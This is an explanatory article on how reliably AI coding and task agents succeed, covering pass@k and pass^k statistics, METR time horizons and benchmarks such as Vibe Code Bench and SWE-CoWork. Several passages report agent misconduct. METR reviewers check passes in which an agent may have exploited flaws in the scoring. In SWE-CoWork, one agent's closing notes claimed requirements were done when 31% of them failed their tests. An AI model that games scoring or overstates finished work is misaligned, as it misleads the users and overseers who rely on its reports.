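# How reliably language models complete multi-step tasks: single attempts, repeated attempts and selected anecdotes

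## What is the difference between single-shot and iterated use, and what counts as success?

A language model is a computer program that answers written requests by generating text, such as an essay, a contract clause or computer code, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers have connected these models to tools such as a command line and a web browser, and people now give them whole jobs, like building a website, repairing a fault in a large program or drawing up a financial model. The models sometimes finish these jobs correctly from a single instruction, and people share those successes widely. It is harder to find out how often this happens, because people use the models in different ways and judge the results by very different standards.

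### One job, one attempt

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. It covers 100 web applications, 19 of which have to take payments. One of the 100 is a parking app of the kind someone starting a business might want, where drivers can find a space in a crowded district, reserve it and pay by card.

In single-shot use, the founder writes a description of about a page in ordinary English, starts the software and takes the result as it stands, with no outside feedback or human correction. Tran and colleagues impose this condition by telling the model in its instructions that it cannot interact with the user at any point.

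What the founder starts is an agent: a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as running code or editing files, until it declares the task done. The model by itself only produces text. A second piece of software, the harness, reads that text, runs any command it contains, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The harness also decides when the run ends. One complete run, from the instruction to the final submission, is an attempt. ("Trial" is the word in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.)

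Anthropic's engineers add that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, and the harness can matter a good deal. On the public leaderboard of Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 69.85% with the OpenHands harness, 67.39% with Factory and 58.19% with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. A claim that GPT-5.5 can build web apps is therefore incomplete without the harness.

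A single attempt can involve many steps. Vals AI shows between 56 and 264 actions per attempt for one small social-network site, depending on the model, and the rules allow up to five hours or 1,000 steps. Within those limits, the agent can start the parking site, open it in a browser, try to reserve a space, hit an error, change the code and try again. It can also run its own tests hundreds of times. In a separate benchmark, the payments company Stripe asked agents to check their work by making a test purchase in the browser. All of this still counts as single-shot use because nobody outside the agent has told it whether the work is right.

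Vals AI uses "turn" for an agent's internal step, whereas *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a request from the user. A hundred turns can therefore mean one attempt with a hundred internal actions or a hundred separate user requests. It is safer to use "step" for an action inside an attempt and "turn" for a message from outside.

It matters somewhat whether an agent has tested its own work. Tran and colleagues compared 16 models and found that those that used the browser more while building also scored higher (a correlation of 0.72), though stronger models may simply test more. But a passing self-test is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) covers 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, wrote changes to existing programs. In about half of the runs, the agent's first passing self-test came from the same module or file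 that holds the hidden tests, which are automatic checks the agent cannot see or change. In those runs, 28% of the changes still failed the hidden tests.

### Four ways of going back

Iterated use begins when the founder does something more with the result: tries again, checks it, corrects it or builds on it.

The simplest form of iterated use is to run the same instruction five times and keep the best of the five parking sites. The attempts don't build on each other, but more of them raise the chance that at least one is good. Someone still has to recognise the good one. If automatic tests do this, the extra attempts require only money and time. If the founder has to reserve and pay for a space on each of the five sites, the founder is again doing much of the work. For this reason, Snorkel AI (2026), a company that publishes benchmarks of coding agents, separately reports the tasks solved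 on a single trial, on at least one of three, and on all three. The 62.1% it reports for Claude Opus 5 is the single-trial figure.

Retrying after an external check gives the agent information that plain repetition doesn't. Suppose an agent is building a parking site, and an automatic test books the same space for two drivers at the same hour. If the site accepts both bookings, the agent receives the failure message, edits the existing code and submits again. Sobal and colleagues found that returning test results and allowing retries let agents get through up to 12 times as many consecutive requests. This requires a test, though, and the founder of a parking business probably doesn't have one for double bookings.

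A person can do the correcting instead. The founder might notice that drivers who cancel get no refund and tell the agent, or a hired programmer might rewrite the booking logic by hand. The finished site may be excellent, but the agent did not build it unaided, meaning without human correction between the instruction and the final result. Someone who sees only the finished site cannot tell how many corrections people made.

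In a chain of requests, each request builds on the results of the earlier ones. Once the site works, the founder asks for monthly passes, then staff accounts, then a map, and a mistake in the way the site stores bookings can surface eight requests later. Sobal and colleagues had agents build a small server and then make up to 100 rounds of changes to it, with five changes in each round. Among seven open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) working without test feedback, the best combination of model and harness averaged 6.2 rounds before its first failure. The same model, GLM-5, averaged only 1.8 in a different harness. Even when the user never corrects a request, completing ten in a row is much harder than completing one, so chains need a separate count.

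### Why a second attempt can come out differently

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. When an agent reaches the code that stores the time of a booking, for example, the model might give a 70% chance to a continuation that saves local time and 30% to one that saves universal time. The model continues from whichever is drawn, and later code has to fit it. One attempt could therefore produce a site that handles clock changes properly, while another produces a site whose drivers arrive an hour early. A long attempt contains many thousands of draws. Other things also vary from run to run, but the draws alone are enough to make two identical requests produce different results.

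To measure how much results vary between attempts, Tran and colleagues gave three models the same six specifications five times each and graded each of the 90 resulting applications once. They also graded a fixed set of applications five times each, to see how much of the variation came from the grader. Between 74% and 93% of the variation in scores, depending on the model, came from differences between the applications. So the founder who runs the instruction twice should expect two different sites, possibly of quite different quality.

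### What counts as a success

An agent's closing message is not evidence of whether it succeeded. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For the parking site, the evidence is a charge in Stripe's records and a reserved space that nobody else can take. A wrong result that the agent submits as complete is a silent miss, and it harms the founder more than a crash because customers find it first.

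Even when only the outcome is judged, "correct" can mean at least three things: the result passes a set of tests, it meets the whole specification, or a professional would accept it.

Passing tests is the easiest kind of success to measure. *Vibe Code Bench* uses a separate browser agent to work through between 6 and 23 scripted workflows for each application, such as signing up or making a purchase. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and the application's score is the share of workflows that pass. GPT-5.3-Codex led in March 2026 with 61.8%. Only 8.8% of the applications from the top five entries passed every workflow, so a score of 61.8% does not mean that 62% of the applications fully worked. Scores have risen steeply since (Vals AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.77% on 11 November 2026), but Vals AI still reports that no model consistently delivers applications that pass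 every test. Scores also depend on which model does the grading. When Tran and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the grader, it agreed with human reviewers on about 36% of the individual steps, against about 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they adopted.

Meeting the whole specification is a harder standard, since one missing feature is enough to fail. *Vibe Code Bench* gives partial credit, while *ViBench*, another benchmark of web applications, counts only applications that are fully correct on the first try. Claude Opus 4.6 led *ViBench* with 46%. In Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the same code can get very different scores depending on the rule for success. Agents build a program and then extend it in stages, with 196 stages in all. In one set of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed the core tests at 139 stages (70.92%) and all the tests for the stage at 63 (32.14%). If a stage counts only when every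 earlier stage is also right, the figure falls to 28 (14.29%).

Whether a professional would accept a piece of work depends on more than whether it passes tests. The most direct measurement of this is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what wrote them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections concerned style, but others were for code that failed to fix the problem or broke something else. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the exact share may well have changed.

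Professional reviewers' judgments are also noisy. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged, and the "roughly half" figure already adjusts for this. METR limits its conclusion to single-shot use because the agents had one attempt and no reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer usually gets to respond to comments. The result is therefore little evidence of what the same models could do with feedback.

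Beyond working code, professionals want adequate tests, documentation, formatting, and code that others can read and maintain, according to METR's *Research Update* (2025). A professional looking at the parking site would also check whether one driver can see another's details, but Tran and colleagues did not grade security, code quality or visual design. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports both behaviour and quality for the same runs. GPT-5.4 passed all the behavioural checks in 41.1% of runs, but passed both the behavioural and quality checks in only 16.8%. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* similarly fails any solution with a defect that a maintainer would consider disqualifying.

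Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests from real projects can be too strict, because their writers meant them to check one particular change, and a different but valid solution may fail them. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.5 failing a flight-booking task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. On METR's evidence, tests reject valid work much less often than they overrate an agent's work, at least on SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid work in one of them.

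### Has it ever happened, or how often does it happen?

"An agent built a working parking site, with payments, from one page of English" is an existence claim. One successful attempt makes it true, however many later attempts fail. Stripe words such a claim properly when it reports that "in one run" an agent completed a checkout with Stripe's digital wallet.

The founder needs to know what share of all attempts at a given kind of job end correctly and without help. Calculating that rate requires counting the failures as well as the successes, including the failures nobody posted. It also requires specifying the kind of job, because GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of workflows on applications with no outside services and 30% on the seven applications that needed both payments and email. Finally, it requires a single definition of "correct", fixed before the counting starts.

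The same runs can support both sorts of statement. The top five entries in Tran and colleagues' ranking produced 250 test applications. The reported percentages convert to 22 perfect applications and 32 that passed no workflow. Someone could show only the 22 on a web page, and all of them would be genuine, but a visitor would not learn that only about one attempt in eleven was perfect.

Existence claims are still useful because they show that a model can do a task. Sometimes one success is enough. Someone who needs a single mathematical proof, and has software that can check it, can discard a thousand failed attempts. But one success among many failures is not enough for the founder who opens to customers next week, or for a company that plans to order a site like this every day.

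Even with an accurate success rate, that company may not know which jobs the agent will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that average success cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often. An agent with a 60% success rate might always succeed at six of ten kinds of site and always fail at the other four, so the company can learn which jobs to give to a programmer. If it instead succeeds 60% of the time at every kind of site, somebody has to check every site.

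## How is success across repeated attempts calculated?

Researchers run each task several times and calculate three numbers, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, to distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random.

Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are all calculated from p, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in one attempt. If p is 0.75 for the founder's parking site, three in four attempts produce a correct site on average. Pass@1 is p averaged over all the tasks in a benchmark. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All k attempts at a task fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k. With three attempts at the parking site, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. Researchers calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task, then average the results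 across the benchmark.

Multiplying chances like this assumes that the attempts are independent. Each one has to start from the same instruction and a clean copy of the files, with nothing carried over from the others. If the founder sends back an error message and asks for a fix, pass@k no longer applies.

### Where the measures came from

Pass@k comes from research on generating short programs, where one working program out of many was enough. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that translated pseudocode (a program's steps written in near-English) into code. The system's first choice of translation succeeded 25.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 44.7% when the system could compile up to 100 candidates and search for one that passed the test cases.

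*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the measure standard, though it credits Kulal's group with it. The paper introduced Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, and HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with about eight tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem, and with 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests for 70.2% of them. Chen and colleagues argued that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes roughly imitates the way programmers try things and fix bugs.

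That reasoning doesn't apply to customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has an agent talk to a simulated customer, played by another language model, and change orders in a shop's database or bookings in an airline's. The grader then compares the final database with the correct one. A customer whose refund went to the wrong card can't pick the best of eight conversations, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. Each attempt uses the same customer request and starting database, but the wording of the conversation varies.

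GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, and its pass^8 was under 25%. Sierra later reported that the best models were passing 80% of retail tasks on single attempts, and that Anthropic had started to discuss pass^k in the documents it publishes with new models.

### Estimating from a limited number of attempts

Nobody knows p exactly. A tester runs n attempts at a task and counts the c that succeed. The fraction c/n is a fair estimate of pass@1, and Yao and colleagues give these estimates for the other two measures:

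pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Suppose six of eight attempts at the parking site succeeded, and the founder wants to know pass^4. There are 70 ways to choose four attempts out of eight, and 15 of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21. The pass@4 estimate is 1, because with only two failures every group of four contains a success.

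The right estimate comes from picking four of the eight attempts one at a time, without putting any back. The first pick is a success with probability 6/8. Five successes then remain among seven attempts, so the next probability is 5/7, followed by 4/6 and 3/5, and the product is 0.21. The shortcut (c/n)^k gives 0.75^4, or 0.32, which is about 50% higher. It uses 6/8 all four times, as if the tester put each attempt back before picking again, so it can count the same success more than once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that reusing an old run is not the same as getting a fresh one.

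They also explain the bias by noting that good and bad luck don't cancel out when you raise a number to a power. Suppose a task has p = 0.5 and a tester makes only two attempts. The true pass^2 is 0.25. The shortcut gives 1 when both attempts succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, 0.25 when one succeeds, which happens half the time, and 0 when both fail. Its average is 0.375. The counting formula gives 1 when both succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25, the true value.

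The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, errs in the other direction. Chen and colleagues found that it consistently underestimates pass@k, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. Two laboratories could therefore publish different scores for the same agent just because one ran more attempts.

The gap between the shortcut (c/n)^k and the counting formula depends on how close k is to n. The explainer *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) defines pass^k as (c/n)^k. In its example, an agent rebooks flights correctly in 70 of 100 attempts, so pass^3 is 34.3%. The counting formula gives 33.9%, a small difference. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and k is 8. The shortcut would give 17%, while the counting formula gives 2.2%.

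The 2.2% is unreliable on its own, because nine successes out of ten would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. An estimate that varies this much is useful only when averaged over many tasks, where the errors even out. For this one task, 17% is a more sensible guess.

The counting formula also can't be used when k is larger than n. For these cases, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate how p is distributed across the tasks and calculate pass^k from that distribution. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions, using ten attempts per question to estimate pass^60. Its estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the shortcut. They still recommend the counting formula whenever there are enough attempts to use it.

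### Two agents that both average 60%

Suppose three agents each face the same ten kinds of parking site. Agent A has a 60% chance of succeeding on every kind. Agent B always succeeds on six kinds and always fails on the other four. Agent C, which is probably the most realistic, has a 90% chance on five kinds and a 30% chance on the other five.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | pass^2 | pass^8 |
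|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60% on every kind | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.017 |
| B: six kinds always, four never | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: five kinds at 90%, five at 30% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

If the founder orders eight sites from agent A, at least one will almost certainly be good, but the founder has to check all eight to find it. With agent B, eight attempts are no better than one, because it either always succeeds or always fails on a given kind of site. The founder therefore needs to check each kind only once.

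For two attempts, pass^2 exactly equals the square of pass@1 plus the variance of p across tasks. Agent A has a variance of 0, so its pass^2 is 0.36. Agent B has a variance of 0.24, so its pass^2 is 0.60. Pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice pass@1, so when pass@1 is fixed, raising one lowers the other.

For larger k, the average success rate only sets limits on pass^k, and the exact value depends on how success rates vary across tasks. Pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard and highest when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. An agent that averages 60% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.017 to 0.60.

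Real agents fall between A and B. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every retail task in τ-bench, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was under 25%, which looks much more like agent C's. Codex's chance of success also varied across problems. If each sample had had a 28.8% chance of solving any given HumanEval problem, 100 samples per problem would have solved essentially all of them, but they solved 70.2%. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For the last problem, the chance that at least one of 100 samples passes is only 39%.

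Hard problems like that one are why pass@k tends to flatten out as k grows. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that when a benchmark has enough tasks with p close to zero, the average of that chance across tasks shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k+1), or about 1% after 100 attempts.

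Anthropic's description of the two measures, in which pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by k = 10, is true of agent A but not of agent B. It doesn't fit well with measurements either. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent using GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop computer tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%.

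Two agents can also tie on one measure and differ on another. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on instructions with missing or unclear details, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 both had a pass@3 of 49.0% on one group of tasks, but GPT-Sol's pass^3 was 25.5% and GLM-5.3's was 31.3%. On another group, GLM-5.3 had a higher pass@3 than a model labelled DS-Flash (52.6% to 51.6%) but a lower pass^3 (11.5% to 15.1%), so which of the two is better there depends on the intended use.

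Together, the measures can show how a model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after extra training on simulated business tasks such as banking support and retail. The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. Pass@20 barely changed, while the estimates of pass^k rose. They think the training mostly made the model more dependable at tasks it could already sometimes do, and did little to help it do new ones.

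### Which measure suits which use

Pass@k suits work where an external check can identify a good result and failed attempts do little harm. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score for the best of k samples, chosen by an "oracle" that knows the tests. They measured the oracle's effect using a version of Codex with further training. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100 samples. When they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain came from having the tests, so a founder without them is unlikely to get a success rate close to pass@100.

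Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects more strongly in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, calling the measure "exponentially forgiving". Rolling one particular number on a twenty-sided die works 5% of the time, but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. There is nearly always some k that makes a bad agent look good, and people are usually dissatisfied with one good result in ten tries. Brooker accepts pass@k where the tasks are simple, the checks are reliable and no person has to look at the failures. That seems right, and it covers some important work, including the search for proofs that a computer can check.

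Pass@k can also help find faults in a benchmark. Anthropic's engineers say that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

Pass@1 is the right figure for the typical user, who asks once and uses whatever comes back. Anthropic says it is also the figure that matters most often in coding. Running each task several times is still useful, because it makes the estimate of pass@1 more precise without changing what it means. Settings tuned for pass@k may not suit pass@1. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, and found that the best value for one of their smaller models was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100 samples. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which raises the chance that at least one of many is correct but can make each one less likely to be correct.

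Pass^k suits a recurring job where someone uses every result. If the parking company has an agent prepare the same accounts every month, pass^12 is the chance of a year without a mistake.

In τ-bench, pass^8 is the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at the same customer's request. People often misread pass^k as the chance of serving k different customers in a row, and both *AgentWorld* and *Pass@k vs Pass^k* explain it that way. If eight customers arrive with requests drawn at random from the ten kinds, agents A and B each have a 60% chance of success with each customer. The chance that all eight go well is 1.7% for both agents, even though agent B's pass^8 is 0.60.

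A company with a mixed stream of requests can therefore predict how many will fail from pass@1 alone. It can use pass^k to see whether the same requests keep failing, and could then send those to its staff.

A company that wants to hand over a whole category of work needs to know how reliably an agent handles the varied requests within that category. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) calculates pass^k over different instances of one type of task in business software. With Claude Opus 4.6, an agent that worked through typed commands succeeded on 78.7% of tasks, but it handled ten out of ten instances for only 40.6% of the task types.

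## How often do current agents finish complex programming tasks unaided?

Published success rates for programming work in late 2026 range from above 90% to below 10%, even for the strongest models. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.77% on the web applications in *Vibe Code Bench*. That same month, the best agent completed 8 of the 101 assignments in SWE-CoWork, a new benchmark of larger jobs in existing programs. The jobs differ in size, in how fully the instructions describe them, and in how graders treat a nearly finished result. Size is the easiest of these to measure, and METR's scale for it is the most widely quoted.

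### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it is expected to complete at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

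The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and the amount of text it can generate. (In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives eight attempts as typical.) Each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers check passes in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct the score if necessary.

METR then fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards 0% for very long ones. The predicted chance of success at a task that takes people t hours is

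p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits the curve to each agent's results by adjusting h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where p is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 gave roughly h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts 80% success on tasks that take a person about 70 minutes, 90% on tasks of about 18 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 20 seconds. (METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and small choices in the analysis would change the answer a lot.) The curve also predicts that the agent would fail about a third of four-hour tasks.

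Failures on easy tasks can also raise the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on trivial tasks flatten it, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon is therefore probably the better guide for someone who wants to hand over work, though METR's alternative ways of drawing the curve changed this horizon by up to a factor of two for Opus 4.6.

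An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete by how long they take people, not how long the agent can work by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. METR's times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a new hire. Someone who already knows the code would need less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't cover an employee's working day. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task. An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed at some two-hour tasks every time and at others never, so it doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each one.

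METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people rather than a program judged the whole result.

### Why the earlier tasks ran out at 16 hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes, a little over five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By then it was running short of tasks hard enough to test the agents.

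To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take over 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR recalculated it without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. The suite has so few long tasks that, for an agent that can already do many of them, five tasks can change the horizon by several hours.

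Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also make the strongest agents look somewhat better than they are. By METR's analysis, about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest estimates are disproportionately likely to be too long. One correction that METR tried would cut these agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the plausible range runs from no cut to 60%.

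Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Because the interval is so wide, Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This is a limit of the tasks and isn't evidence that agents stopped improving at 16 hours.

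### The update of 20 November 2026

METR then added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended.

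*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. With its earlier suite, METR measured a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (about 2.9 months) for those released since 2024. The new figure lies between the two, so the growth METR saw before has continued beyond the range of its old tasks.

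Faisal cites a horizon of one working week but doesn't give the success rate. METR's best-known figures are 50% horizons, and if this is one of them, about half of the attempts at week-long tasks fail. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, a weakness it shares with the old long tasks. Random errors in the estimates will partly cancel across many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate would not.

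Some of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR included too few such tasks to show a trend yet, and the working-week figure applies to work with a checkable answer.

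*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time horizons, which are measured on checkable tasks, with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about ordinary work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons for the same models extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

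Those longer figures are Naam's reconstructions from a general index of AI capability kept by the research group Epoch AI, not METR's measurements, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is in little doubt, because OpenAI reported that its own models do worse on the work its employees assign than on the tasks in METR's original suite. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

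### Larger jobs with thinner instructions

Agents have improved fastest on tasks where someone has already written down the problem. On SWE-bench, GPT-4 resolved about 1.7% of tasks at first, and a better harness later raised the rate to about 12.5%. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the best systems scored above 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark, by late 2024 and above 70% by late 2025. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that scores on the familiar programming benchmarks have since risen so high that they barely separate the leading models.

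Rates are much lower on code that companies keep private. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) has ten tasks, such as getting billing right or moving customers to a new system, set in working code licensed from businesses. An agent has to discover and follow each company's rules. Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness had the highest success rate in September 2026, at 38.8%. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness, each with eight attempts per task, so 38.8% is about 31 successes in 80 attempts. Each task makes up a tenth of the score, so a different choice of tasks could easily have moved it by ten points or more.

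*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) uses larger tasks with even less detailed instructions. Each of its 101 tasks is a change to a different real program, and the programs span 11 programming languages. The reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. The agent gets a handoff note of a little over 200 words and has eight hours to finish.

The agent joins a simulated software company and has to find most of the information it needs. It has 26 colleagues, all played by GPT-5.6 Terra, and each knows only part of the job. On average, six colleagues hold requirements for an assignment, and other requirements are in a project board, documents, old chats and earlier code changes, some of which conflict. The agent has to ask the right people, resolve the contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a note for whoever comes next. The colleagues explain what the company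 wants, but nobody reviews or corrects the code, so the work is still unaided.

Hidden tests decide the result. The target tests are the ones that fail on the old code and should pass once the new work is in place. Xuan tested eleven models, and Cornelißen gives the scores of the best three:

| Model | Target tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
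| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and learned about 2% of the requirements they held.

Xuan's analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 shows how a stronger agent loses track of a job. The agent took 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never returned to the question. Of the failed tests that Xuan could link to a requirement, 56% were for features that the agent knew were required but had not built or had built wrongly. In its closing notes, the agent reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests.

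### How 63% of tests becomes 8% of assignments

SWE-CoWork counts an assignment as complete only if all its tests pass. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of 101 assignments and passed an average of 62.9% of the tests per assignment. If every assignment carries equal weight in that average, it passed an average of about 60% of the tests on the other 93. These results are consistent with an agent that passes more than half the tests on nearly every assignment but completes few of them.

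A rough calculation shows why Opus 5.5 completed only 7 of the 101 assignments. It reported 826 requirements as done, about eight per assignment, and 69% of them passed. If each of eight requirements independently has a 69% chance of being right, all eight are right 0.69^8, or about 5%, of the time, which is close to the actual 7%. The match is partly luck. The real assignments also contain requirements that the agent never reported, which should lower the figure, and failures tend to bunch together in the same assignments, which raises it.

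*Vibe Code Bench* found a very similar gap in March 2026, although its tasks came with much better instructions. The leading model completed 61.8% of workflows, while 8.8% of the top five entries' applications were perfect. Claude Fable 5.2's 93.77% is also an average of partial scores.

Xuan also gave two of the models every requirement at the start, so they didn't need to ask anyone. GPT-6 Astra's share of passed tests rose by about 16 points, to nearly 79%, but the number of assignments it completed stayed at eight. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of tests passed in its unfinished assignments rose from about 60% to about 77%. If the failures had been scattered at random, with the same eight requirements per assignment, the overall rise from 63% to 79% should have multiplied the number of completed assignments by about six. It's more likely that most of the assignments contain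 some part that GPT-6 Astra could not get right however well it was described, though with counts this small, another set of runs could give a different result.

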